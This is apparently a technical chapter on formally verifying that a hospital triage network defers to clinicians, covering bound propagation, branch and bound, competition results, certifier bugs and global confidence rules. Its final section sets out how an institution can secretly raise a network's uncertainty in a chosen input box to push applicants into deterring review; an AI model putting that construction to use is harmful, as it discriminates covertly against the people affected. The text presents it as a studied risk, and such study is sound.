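Suppose $f$ is the score for "urgent" minus the score for "routine", and the system defers when $f$ is below 2.5. This corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 92.4%.

The sum $x_1+x_2$ lies in $[0,2]$ and the difference $x_1-x_2$ lies in $[-1,1]$. After ReLU, the ranges are $[0,2]$ and $[0,1]$, so the output lies in $[0,3]$. The proof fails because 3 is above 2.5. But no input gives an output of 3, since the first neuron reaches 2 only if $x_2=1$ and the second reaches 1 only if $x_2=0$. Interval bounds don't account for both neurons depending on the same $x_2$.

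CROWN, a more precise method, keeps track of this dependence by bounding each neuron with a linear function of the inputs. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* gives the rule for a neuron whose input $z$ can have either sign, with limits $l<0<u$:

$$\text{ReLU}(z)\leq\frac{u}{u-l}(z-l).$$

For the second neuron, this gives $\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)\leq(x_1-x_2+1)/2$. The first neuron's input is never negative, so its output is exactly $x_1+x_2$. Adding the two gives

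$$f(x)\leq 1.5x_1+0.5x_2+0.5\leq 2.5,$$

which just misses, since the system defers only *below* 2.5.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses the same network to introduce a method for comparing pairs of inputs. It bounds the network's output to $[0,3]$ using a zonotope, a shape that also records how each neuron depends on the inputs. The paper's error term for the second neuron is twice as large as it needs to be, and using the smallest valid term brings the upper limit back to 2.5.

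### Splitting into cases

The second neuron causes all the trouble because its input can be positive or negative. So the verifier considers the two cases separately:

- If $x_1\geq x_2$, the second neuron outputs $x_1-x_2$, so $f(x)=2x_1\leq 2$.
- If $x_1<x_2$, the second neuron outputs 0, so $f(x)=x_1+x_2\leq 2$.

Every input belongs to one of the cases, so the output never exceeds 2 and the system defers on the whole region. The first case needs the linear expressions, because interval bounds would still constrain $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ separately and give a limit of 3.

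The verifier could split the inputs instead of the neuron. If it cuts the range of $x_2$ into three equal parts, interval bounds alone give a limit of about 2.33 in each part, which is enough. This suits networks with few inputs, such as the hospital's network with its four measurements, but not networks that take images with thousands of pixels.

Larger networks need many splits. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, describe the general procedure, called branch and bound:

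1. Bound the output over the whole region, and stop if the bound proves the condition.
2. Otherwise, pick a ReLU neuron and create two subproblems, one in which its input is at least 0 and one in which it is negative.
3. Bound the output in each subproblem, using the neuron's sign as an additional constraint.
4. Split every subproblem that remains unproved, and continue until none is left.

A split usually brings a subproblem closer to a proof. Ren and colleagues found that the bound got worse in at most 3.4% of splits on each of the five networks they tested. Their method therefore makes several splits at once without computing the bounds in between, which cut the average verification time by 17% to 30%.

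Once the verifier has fixed the sign of every neuron, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can settle the question exactly. The procedure is therefore complete, meaning that with unlimited time, and ignoring rounding, it ends with a proof or a counterexample. Other complete solvers give the whole problem to a general-purpose tool, for example by representing each neuron's sign as a 0-or-1 variable.

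The proof is difficult because there are so many cases to check. A network with 300 ReLU neurons has up to $2^{300}$ combinations of signs, about $2\times10^{90}$. Good bounds eliminate nearly all of them in many practical problems, but probably not in every problem. The *Reluplex* paper proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every verification problem in polynomial time unless P = NP.

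The proof of hardness turns logic puzzles into networks. In the problem 3-SAT, the task is to make each variable true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where a condition looks like "A or B or not C". Ladner and colleagues describe a set of test problems based on the same idea. Each input stands for one variable, half the network computes whether the conditions hold, and the other half rules out inputs other than 0 and 1. The network has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on all networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Finding a counterexample is no harder than other problems of this type, because anyone who has one can quickly check it by running the network.

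### What each verdict allows the hospital to claim

If a sound verifier proves the condition, the hospital can claim that the network, with the weights and threshold the verifier analysed, defers on every input in $R$.

A counterexample refutes the claim. The hospital can confirm it by running the network on those readings, so it doesn't have to trust the verifier. Even if no infant could have those readings, a broken sensor could produce them, so it is safer to retrain the network or send such readings to a clinician by rule than to remove them from $R$.

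A timeout supports neither claim. Even if the verifier runs for a week without finding a counterexample, the hospital can't infer from this how likely the network is to defer, because the difficulty of the search depends on the network's structure as well as on the answer. The hospital can allow more time, train a network that is easier to verify, or divide $R$ into smaller boxes and claim deferral only for those with a proof.

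Some tools report that a property holds without proving it. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, samples inputs and searches for the highest and lowest outputs. If the values it finds don't violate the property, it reports that the property holds. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound", and it gave two wrong answers on 21 problems about image generators. Another entrant, NNV, has a mode based on conformal prediction that provides only a probabilistic guarantee. The hospital therefore has to know which method produced a verdict before calling the verdict a proof.

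### Certified low confidence on unfamiliar images

Bitterwolf and colleagues introduced proofs of low confidence for unfamiliar images that resemble a network's ordinary inputs. Their chimpanzee photograph, with its guaranteed limit of 22.7%, is one example. The limit comes from bounding the differences between the class scores. One can write the probability of class $k$ as

$$p_k(x)=\frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}e^{-(g_k(x)-g_l(x))}}.$$

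Suppose interval bounds show that no difference between two scores exceeds $d$ anywhere in the perturbation ball. Each of the $K$ terms in the sum is then at least $e^{-d}$, so the sum is at least $Ke^{-d}$ and

$$\max_k p_k(x)\leq\frac{e^{d}}{K}.$$

With ten classes and $d=0.8$, confidence is at most $e^{0.8}/10$, or 22.3%. If the hospital used such a network with a threshold of 0.95, the network would provably defer on every image in the ball.

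The term with $l=k$ is always 1, so a slightly better limit is $1/(1+9e^{-0.8})$, or 19.8%. Bitterwolf and colleagues use the simpler limit in training and calculate a tighter one from the individual differences when they report results. They bound each difference directly, using the difference between the two classes' weights in the last layer, which gives tighter limits than bounding each score separately and then subtracting.

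Bounds like these are useless for an ordinary network, because the limits grow too wide as they pass through the layers. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the training loss for unfamiliar images:

$$\log\Big(\frac{d^2}{2}+1\Big).$$

Training then adjusts the weights to give both low confidence and narrow limits. The unfamiliar images came from a large general collection, and some showed the same kinds of object as the ordinary training images. Penalising those overlapping images would also have lowered confidence on familiar images, so for the ten-class photographs the researchers applied the worst-case penalty only to the 80% of unfamiliar images that were easiest to certify.

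The drawback of this method is that it restricts the whole classifier to a design simple enough for interval bounds. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, leave the classifier alone and add a small second network that estimates the probability $q(x)$ that an image is familiar. With $c_k(x)$ as the classifier's own probability for class $k$, the combined system reports

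$$p_k(x)=q(x)\,c_k(x)+\frac{1-q(x)}{K}.$$

Even if an attacker pushes $c_k(x)$ to 1, the confidence is at most $1/K+q(x)(K-1)/K$. If there are ten classes and we can prove that $q(x)$ stays below 0.1 throughout the ball, the confidence stays below 19% there. The proof only has to cover the small network, so the classifier can be any size.

The table shows how well confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar images. The last two columns show how often a random familiar image gets higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing would give 50%. The guaranteed figure allows for the worst possible change to each unfamiliar image, provided no pixel changes by more than the listed share of the brightness range.

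| Method and familiar images | Accuracy | Limit per pixel | Unfamiliar images | Unaltered | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, handwritten digits | 98.7% | 30% | Clothing | 100.0% | 78.0% |
| 2020, house numbers | 96.3% | 3% | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 98.1% |
| 2020, CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 1% | CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 42.3% |
| 2021, CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 1% | House numbers | 98.3% | 53.3% |
| 2021, CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | 1% | CIFAR-10 | 76.6% | 17.3% |
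| 2021, animals from ImageNet | 97.3% | 1% | Flowers | 96.9% | 57.5% |
| 2021, animals from ImageNet | 97.3% | 1% | Cars | 99.9% | 65.7% |

For ordinarily trained networks, the guaranteed figure is 0%. The newer method is about 5 percentage points more accurate on CIFAR-10 than the older one and works for large photographs. But most of its guarantees are only slightly better than guessing, and its guarantee for CIFAR-100 is much worse.

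These figures also don't refer to any particular threshold, which a system needs to decide when to defer. Meinke and colleagues considered thresholds that accept 95% of familiar images. At such a threshold, no method available at the time could guarantee a useful limit on the share of altered unfamiliar images the system would accept. A hospital that wanted its system to accept a high share of familiar scans would have had practically no guarantee that it would defer on altered unfamiliar ones.

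Each proof covers only the ball around one chosen image. Judging whether the network would also have low confidence around other unfamiliar images requires statistics, and the guaranteed figures in the table are averages over test images. If the hospital drew 300 unfamiliar scans at random and a verifier proved deferral around every one, the hospital could conclude with 95% confidence that the verifier could do the same for at least 99% of unfamiliar scans of the same kinds.

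### How large a network verifiers can handle

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 verification competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part the year before. The 2026 winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN's linear bounds with branch and bound and processes thousands of subproblems at once on a graphics processor (GPU). It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

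| Problems | Parameters in each network | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Database and video-streaming systems | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 of 194 |
| Malware classification | 102,000–1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 of 150 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

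The ACAS Xu problems originally took between seconds and days each, and some never finished. Three tools now solve every one within a time limit of about two minutes.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, but some of its problems allowed changes to only one pixel. The winner solved only 38 of 60 problems about much smaller image networks that researchers had trained for certification. The organiser who proposed these 60 deliberately included many that α,β-CROWN had solved slowly or not at all in earlier runs. Conversely, an intentionally simple entrant that uses linear bounds without any splitting solved 1,551 of the 3,373 problems. The hospital therefore can't treat a solution rate of 94% as its chance of success with its own network.

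The controller problems are the most encouraging for the hospital because they require a property to hold over the whole range of possible states and have about as many inputs as the hospital's network. If the hospital keeps its network small, it can probably prove deferral throughout $R$. For a network that reads scans, current tools can prove deferral around individual scans, but proving it over an equally broad region of images is much harder.

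Memory also limits verification, because the usual software must keep all the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds on one GPU. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* tests two ways of splitting them between two GPUs. One divides both the weights and the calculation, which cuts peak memory from about 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes for one very wide network. But it replaces some linear bounds with interval bounds, and for a six-layer network the resulting bounds were off by more than 700.

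The other method stores half the weights on each GPU and reassembles each layer when the calculation reaches it. It gives the same bounds as one GPU and cuts peak memory by 34% to 39% for wide networks. This saving disappears once the verifier starts splitting the problem into subproblems, because it stores a separate set of adjustable slopes for the linear bounds of each one. In one test, these slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes, while the weights took up 1.5 megabytes.

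### Errors in the proof

A proof can be wrong about the network in use even if the verifier's mathematics is correct. Computers round numbers, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In double-precision arithmetic, $(10^{16}+1)-10^{16}$ gives 0, but $(10^{16}-10^{16})+1$ gives 1. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) identifies the order of operations and the number of digits as the two main sources of such differences. A verifier may prove that a network defers in exact arithmetic, but rounding on a hospital's computer may make the same network answer.

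The hospital can reduce this risk by requiring a margin between the output's upper bound and the threshold for deferring. In the worked example, the output never exceeds 2 and the system defers below 2.5, so a rounding error would have to reach 0.5 to stop the system from deferring. Rounding errors are far smaller than that in a small network with weights of ordinary size, but they may not be if somebody has deliberately chosen extreme weights.

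Rounding also complicates the competition's scoring. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the limits of the input region, so two tools could in principle give opposite answers and both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the region. If its output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool that found it still gets full points, but the organisers don't penalise tools that reported a proof.

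Verifying the program code that runs the network, including its rounding, avoids part of the problem. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested seven general-purpose software verifiers on 912 such problems. Most verdicts were inconclusive, and about 3% were wrong. One verifier, CBMC, gave 492 conclusive verdicts, of which 121 were wrong.

Programming mistakes can be worse than rounding errors. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined Leino and colleagues' program for certifying that small changes to an input can't alter a network's answer. The program calculates a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the differences between class scores can change as the input changes. If the highest score leads by enough, no small change to the input can give another class the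 top score.

To exploit a bug in this calculation, Tobler and colleagues took a network that recognises handwritten digits and repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer while doubling those in its last layer. The changes cancel out, so the network behaved as before, but the program now calculated a constant that was far too small. It certified the network as correct and robust on 98.42% of 10,000 test images. Tobler and colleagues found successful attacks on 8,682 of the certified images.

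A second bug made the program certify any output in which all the scores were equal. Equal scores mean that the network can't distinguish the classes, so a system with a confidence threshold should defer on these inputs. In a third bug, rounding turned the constant into 0 for networks with very small weights.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in tool for proving that code meets its specification. Their proof rules out the two bugs, and the certifier avoids the rounding fault by calculating with exact fractions. Some rounding problems remain outside the certifier. The hospital would also need to adapt it for deferral, because it certifies robustness.

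Tools in the competition also give wrong answers. In 2026, the organisers counted one answer from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. But they can usually detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so they include some problems whose answers they already know and others with hidden counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss.

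Better still, the verifier can produce a proof that a separate program checks. For the worked example, the proof would consist of the two cases and the inequalities $2x_1\leq 2$ and $x_1+x_2\leq 2$, which anyone can check without knowing how the verifier found them. The checker can be much simpler than the verifier, so it is easier to get right. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) explain in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* that few verifiers produce such proofs because a proof has to record every split, which can make it very large, and because the verifier may have to switch off some of the shortcuts that make it fast.

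Elboher and colleagues propose to shorten proofs by merging neurons with similar limits into a smaller network. The complete proof then has two parts, one showing that the smaller network has the required property and the other showing that the original must have it too. The researchers had not yet tested how much shorter this makes the proofs. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require a checkable proof for every property that a tool reports as proved, but in 2026 they still accepted such reports without one.

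## Verifying confidence rules without listing regions

The proofs so far all need a region such as $R$, or a set of images with a ball around each. The hospital could instead try to prove that a single rule, stated in terms of the network's own confidence, holds for every possible input, so that nobody has to describe the patients who need a human. The rule limits how the network's answers can differ between similar patients.

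### The asymmetric and symmetric rules

The simplest rule would give any two similar patients the same class. No useful classifier can satisfy it, because on either side of the boundary between two classes there are inputs as close together as one likes. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, therefore apply the requirement only to confident answers. Let $h(x)$ be the network's most likely class and $\operatorname{conf}(x)$ its confidence. Their rule, now known as the asymmetric one, is

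$$\forall x,x' \text{ with } d(x,x')\leq\epsilon:\quad \operatorname{conf}(x)>\tau\ \Rightarrow\ h(x)=h(x').$$

No change of size $\epsilon$ or less can alter the class of an input that the network classifies with confidence above $\tau$. In 2026, Athavale and colleagues added a symmetric rule, which applies only if the network is confident about both inputs:

$$\forall x,x' \text{ with } d(x,x')\leq\epsilon:\quad \operatorname{conf}(x)>\tau\ \text{ and }\ \operatorname{conf}(x')>\tau\ \Rightarrow\ h(x)=h(x').$$

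Suppose the hospital's threshold is 0.90, and the network classifies a patient with a saturation of 93% as "routine" with confidence 0.95. If the reading were 91%, the network's most likely class would be "urgent", with confidence 0.60. These two readings break the asymmetric rule for changes of 3 percentage points but not the symmetric one, because the network would defer at 91%. Nobody acts on the network's class for a deferred patient, so the symmetric rule fits the hospital better.

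The asymmetric rule is stricter. If it holds for changes up to $\epsilon$ and the input space is a box, the symmetric rule holds for changes up to $2\epsilon$. This is because the midpoint of two confident inputs at most $2\epsilon$ apart is within $\epsilon$ of both, so it must share its class with each of them. The symmetric rule therefore requires a band of deferred inputs wider than $\epsilon$ between confident "routine" and confident "urgent" answers, and the asymmetric rule requires one wider than $2\epsilon$. If an attacker can shift the saturation by 3 points, the band must be wider than 3 points under the symmetric rule and wider than 6 under the asymmetric rule.

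The scores of a ReLU network change continuously, so as the input moves from one class to another, they pass through a tie, where confidence is at most 0.5. For any threshold above 0.5, every ReLU network therefore has a low-confidence band between classes and satisfies both rules for *some* $\epsilon$ on a bounded input space. A proof is useful only if $\epsilon$ is at least as large as the errors or tampering the hospital expects.

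### Why pairs of runs cost more

It takes a pair of inputs to violate one of these rules, whereas a single input can violate the requirement to defer on $R$. Computer scientists call rules like these 2-safety properties. One way to verify them is to treat two copies of the network as one larger network. For a network with 300 ReLU neurons, this raises the number of possible sign combinations from $2^{300}$ to $2^{600}$. The inputs also range over the whole input space instead of a small ball, so the verifier can fix the signs of far fewer neurons in advance.

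In their 2024 method, Athavale and colleagues run an existing verifier, Marabou, on the doubled network. Marabou can't handle the softmax function exactly, so they replace softmax with an approximation made of straight segments. The error is negligible for two classes but reaches about 0.17 for three, and by their formula it would be 0.33 for five and 0.50 for ten. To certify a three-class network at a threshold of 0.95, they have to prove the rule at about 0.78. With ten classes, they would have to prove the rule at a threshold below 0.5, where the method no longer works.

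They tested four networks with up to 50 neurons each. For one that rates credit applicants, they found counterexamples to the rule at thresholds below 0.70 and proved that it holds above 0.75. The rule doesn't take accuracy into account, and this network was right about only 71% of applicants.

They also write that this proof holds for all input distances. If that is literally true, the network satisfies the rule only because no applicant can have confidence above 0.75, and a system with that threshold would defer on everybody. At a distance that spans the whole input space, a single applicant above 0.75 would force the network to put everyone in the same class, but the counterexamples show that it uses both classes. They tested distances only up to 1, which may not span every input. They do warn that a network with low confidence satisfies the rule trivially.

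The method can also check whether changing a sensitive attribute alters a confident answer. For a network that predicts reoffending, changing the defendant's ethnicity reversed a prediction made with confidence 0.969. The method proved that no such reversal occurs at confidence above 0.999, but the proof took almost three hours.

### Tracking two inputs and their difference

TwoSafe, the 2026 tool, also follows two runs of the network, but it keeps a separate bound on the difference between them. The tiny network from the previous section illustrates the benefit. Subtract 1 from its output, so that a positive result means "urgent" and a negative one "routine":

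$$g(x)=\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)-1.$$

With both inputs between 0 and 1, $g$ lies between $-1$ and 1, so confidence never exceeds 73%. For thresholds below 73%, bounding each run separately can't prove the symmetric rule, because each run could give either answer.

Let each input change by at most 0.1. Then $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ each change by at most 0.2. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the output changes by at most 0.4. For two answers to conflict with confidence above $\tau$, their outputs would have to differ by more than $2\log\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$, which is at least 0.4 for any threshold of 55% or more. The symmetric rule therefore holds at those thresholds. The same argument proves the asymmetric rule for thresholds of about 60% or more.

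TwoSafe uses zonotopes instead of these simple intervals, so it also records how the two runs depend on each other. For a measurement between 0 and 1 that can change by 0.1, it writes the two inputs as

$$x=0.5+0.45a+0.05b,\qquad x'=0.5+0.45a+0.05c,$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ each range from $-1$ to 1. The shared term moves both inputs together, and the other terms move them apart by at most 0.1. Athavale and colleagues proved that this covers exactly the pairs the rule is about. Using one expression for both inputs would miss every pair that differs, and using two unrelated expressions would let the inputs differ by up to 1.

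At the output, TwoSafe uses linear programming to search each pair of different classes for a confident conflict that fits all the bounds. If there is none, the rule holds. Otherwise, the tool splits the problem and searches again. Splitting the range of a measurement would lose the pairs on opposite sides of the cut, so the tool splits the range of $a$, $b$ or $c$ instead.

The table gives the lowest threshold at which TwoSafe proved each rule within two hours. The researchers tried thresholds from 60% to 99%.

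| Task of the network | Inputs | ReLU neurons | Largest change, as a share of the input's scale | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting bar exam results | 4 | 7 | 5% | 60% | 60% |
| Identifying particles at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.1% | 90% | 80% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 300, in six layers of 50 | 0.05% | 70% | 60% |
| Recognising activity from wearable sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.05% | 60% | 60% |
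| The same | 561 | 500 | 0.5% | 99% | 90% |

According to Athavale and colleagues, the 2024 method can handle at most 15 ReLU neurons. On the three larger networks, it ran out of time or memory or returned false counterexamples.

The difficulty of a proof depends on more than the number of neurons. TwoSafe took less than 13 seconds for each proof about the activity network, but nearly two hours and 168,798 splits to prove the symmetric rule on ACAS Xu at a 60% threshold. That proof covers only a small part of the input space because three of the five inputs are confined to narrow ranges. TwoSafe found no input there that reached the threshold, so the rule may hold only because it never applies.

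The permitted changes are small compared with what the attacker can do. If the hospital's saturation scale runs from 50% to 100%, a change of 0.5% of the scale is 0.25 percentage points, while the attacker can shift the reading by 3 points. The bar exam result is more encouraging because it permits a change of 5%, which would be 2.5 points on the hospital's scale. That network has four inputs, like the hospital's, but only seven hidden neurons.

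Larger networks can be verified with a different measure of confidence. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) uses the margin between the highest score and the next highest. Its tool, VHAGaR, searches for the smallest margin above which no permitted change to the input alters the class. It handled image networks with up to 2,077 neurons, with a limit of three hours for each pair of classes.

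The largest of these networks reads handwritten digits. When each pixel could change by up to 5% of the brightness range, the smallest safe margin was on average 25% of the highest margin the network can produce. That is a margin of about 37, at which softmax confidence differs from 1 by roughly $10^{-15}$, so a threshold of 99.99% is far too low to satisfy the asymmetric rule.

Some real digits did exceed this margin. But when a smaller network trained to resist attacks was tested with changes of up to 10%, the safe margin averaged 80% of the maximum, and the best real digits averaged only 73%. A system that answered only above the safe margin would defer on nearly all real digits. These margins are so high partly because the search includes images of meaningless noise. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen include them because nobody has a formal definition of a meaningful image.

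### Proving that the network is right or abstains

Neither rule mentions the true category. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, verify a property that does, although only around labelled images. They give the network $M$ extra outputs that all mean "abstain". For an image $x$ of class $y$, the requirement is

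$$\forall x' \text{ with } d(x,x')\leq\epsilon:\quad \max\{g_y(x'),g_{\perp_1}(x'),\dots,g_{\perp_M}(x')\}\;\geq\;\max_{k\neq y}g_k(x').$$

At every point in the ball, the correct class or one of the abstain outputs scores at least as high as every wrong class.

Having more than one abstain output helps because altered images may lie in several directions from the ordinary ones. In a one-dimensional example from Baharlouei and colleagues, ordinary inputs cluster around 0 and altered ones around $-10$ and 10. A simple classifier with one abstain output can cut off only one side and gets about 34% of cases wrong. With two abstain outputs, the error falls below 10%. Training tends to leave some abstain outputs unused, so the researchers add a penalty for this.

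Their main results are for CIFAR-10:

| Largest change per pixel | Abstain outputs | Right on unaltered images | Proved right or abstaining throughout the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | None | 49.5% | 31.6% |
| 3% | One | 44.4% | 36.4% |
| 3% | Several | 43.3% | 42.5% |
| 6% | None | 31.0% | 21.9% |
| 6% | One | 33.6% | 32.1% |
| 6% | Several | 33.8% | 37.2% |

Part of the improvement from several outputs comes from a more precise verifier. With interval bounds alone, the proved shares are 38.6% and 35.4%.

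In the last row, the share of images on which the network is proved to be correct or to abstain is higher than its accuracy, because abstaining counts as a success in the last column and as a failure in the one before. The network must therefore abstain on at least 3.4% of the unaltered images. A network that always abstained would score 100% in the last column, so a high score there means little without the accuracy.

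Another result in the paper is hard to reconcile with the table. With changes of 3%, an attack succeeded on 60.3% of images, but the proofs rule out attacks on all but 57.5%. An attack can't succeed where a proof rules it out, so the two figures must refer to different networks or count abstentions differently.

The hospital could run the same check around past patients whose correct category it knows. It can't run the check for a new patient, because the condition depends on the correct category, which the network is supposed to find. An accuracy of 43% on unaltered images is also far too low for triage.

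### What the confidence rules allow

If the hospital proves the symmetric rule for its deferral threshold and for shifts of 3 points, an attacker who can make such shifts can't turn an "urgent" answer into a "routine" one. The rule also helps when a patient's condition changes gradually. If nurses measure often enough that consecutive readings differ by at most $\epsilon$, the network can't switch from "routine" to "urgent" without deferring at least once in between.

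But the rule doesn't require any of these answers to be right. Suppose an engineer swaps the network's "urgent" and "routine" labels. The confidences don't change, and neither do the pairs of patients who get matching answers. Both rules therefore hold as before, even though a network that was right about 99% of the patients it answered for is now wrong about 99% of them. The rules also allow some less extreme errors. A network that confidently calls every infant with low saturation "routine" satisfies both rules if any patients it confidently calls "urgent" have inputs far enough from those infants' inputs.

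A designer can also make the rules easier to satisfy by lowering the network's confidence. Dividing all the scores by 10 leaves every predicted class unchanged but moves many inputs below the threshold, where the symmetric rule does not apply. The hospital should therefore report the acceptance rate on real patients at the threshold used in the proof. If the network answers for 80% of patients, the proof is not vacuous, but the network may still be consistently wrong on the infants.

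Neither rule guarantees deferral for any particular patient. Suppose the network's most likely class for an infant's true readings is "routine" with confidence 0.80, so it defers. An attacker then raises the saturation reading by 3 points, and the network answers "routine" with confidence 0.99. Both rules permit this because the class hasn't changed. To rule it out, the hospital still needs either a proof that the network defers throughout $R$ widened by 3 points, or the simple rule that sends these infants to a clinician.

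## Preventing needless or abusive deferral

A network that defers every patient satisfies every requirement to defer that the hospital could write. It defers throughout $R$, however wide the hospital makes that region, and no tampering can stop it from deferring. It also makes no errors of its own. Its selected risk is undefined, because Franc and colleagues define selected risk only for systems that answer some cases. But it would send all 274 patients to clinicians who can see 60 a day.

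The deferral loss does penalise such a network. If the clinicians were wrong about 5% of all patients, the system would make 5,000 errors a year instead of at most 1,800. A proof of deferral doesn't account for this loss, so the hospital needs a second requirement.

### Requirements that rule out constant deferral

The simplest safeguard is a minimum acceptance rate, which the hospital can check with the same kind of test it uses for selected risk. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* builds lower and upper limits on the number of deferred cases into training. But an overall rate doesn't restrict whom the network defers. At an acceptance rate of 80%, the network could still defer every patient over 75 if they made up less than 20% of cases. The hospital therefore needs a separate minimum for each group it wants to protect.

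A utility bound instead penalizes each deferral, and the designer has to decide which deferrals should count. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) points out that a common measure of robustness lets a classifier reject an input without penalty after even an infinitesimal change. It proposes a penalty that depends on the size of the change, and in one version falls steadily as the change grows. This suits the hospital, where an error of 0.1 percentage points in the saturation is ordinary noise, while an error of 3 points suggests a broken sensor or tampering.

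Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, charge nothing for abstaining on cases that an attacker has inserted, as Montasser does. Suppose the learner knows the distribution of ordinary cases, and the correct classifier is of a type with VC dimension $d$. For any $\beta>0$, their algorithm then makes at most

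$$\frac{d\log(1+\beta)}{\log(4/3)}$$

errors in $T$ cases, and the expected number of needless abstentions is at most $2T/\beta$. For a linear classifier on four measurements and 100,000 patients, setting $\beta=100{,}000$ gives at most 200 errors and an average of at most two needless abstentions.

If the learner doesn't know the distribution and the attacker chooses the inserted cases in advance, the trade-off is much worse. An algorithm can keep errors on the order of $T^{\alpha}$ and needless abstentions on the order of $dT^{1-\alpha}$. Blanchard and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better for every type of classifier. With $\alpha=1/2$, this gives about 316 errors and 1,600 needless abstentions, ignoring constants. The hospital also can't assume that some linear classifier is right about every patient, and the bound doesn't limit the clinicians' total work.

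The third option is a region in which the network must answer. Researchers who verify the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks already use such requirements. *Reluplex* proved, among other things, that the system gives no unnecessary turning advice in certain situations. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) includes a property that requires the advice "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft is far enough away. The hospital could let $A$ be the set of adults aged 18 to 50 with a saturation of at least 97%, a heart rate of 60 to 90 and a temperature of 36.0 to 37.5 °C, and require

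$$\forall x\in A:\quad r(x)=0 .$$

A network that always defers violates this immediately. A verifier can check the requirement in the same way as deferral on $R$.

Wrongly including a patient in $A$ is more dangerous than including too many patients in $R$, which only wastes clinicians' time. A 40-year-old having a heart attack may have four normal readings, and the requirement would then forbid the network from handing the patient to a clinician. The hospital should keep $A$ small and use acceptance rates to control needless deferral elsewhere.

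### Uneven deferral without bad intent

*Too Much of the Same* (2026) tested several deferral methods on data with real human annotations. All of them deferred the minority class disproportionately, though none was designed to. The rarer the researchers made a class in the training data, the larger its share of the deferred cases. A network that has seen few examples of a class is often unsure about it.

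Uneven deferral may still be illegal. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) examines UK law through examples from consumer credit and predicting reoffending, and concludes that abstaining on uncertain cases can amount to unlawful discrimination. It favors "selective friction", in which the human sees the prediction along with a warning that it is uncertain. But in the wildlife-photograph experiment described earlier, people did worse on difficult images when they saw the model's wrong predictions, so the legally safer design may lead to more errors.

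### Lowering confidence on purpose

An institution can also cause uneven deferral deliberately. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. Refusing them openly might attract a regulator's attention, so the lender has its network report high uncertainty about them and sends them into a review so long and demanding that many give up.

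Their Lemma 4.1 shows that this is always possible for a box of inputs, including one that limits only some of the features. One can add neurons to any ordinary feed-forward network so that each class score rises by a chosen non-negative constant inside the box and stays the same outside it. A simplified version of the construction for one feature, with limits $a$ and $b$ and a small width $w$, uses

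$$L(x)=\text{ReLU}(x-a)-\text{ReLU}(x-a-w),$$
$$U(x)=\text{ReLU}(b-x)-\text{ReLU}(b-x-w).$$

$L$ is 0 below $a$ and $w$ above $a+w$, while $U$ is $w$ below $b-w$ and 0 above $b$. The neuron $\text{ReLU}(L+U-w)$ therefore outputs $w$ inside the limits and 0 outside them, apart from a thin strip at each edge where its output rises or falls. The last layer multiplies this output by a constant and adds it to the scores. With $k$ features, the neuron adds up all $2k$ terms and subtracts $(2k-1)w$. The strips are unavoidable because a ReLU network's scores are continuous, so the lemma isn't exactly true at the edges. The lender can make the strips as thin as it likes.

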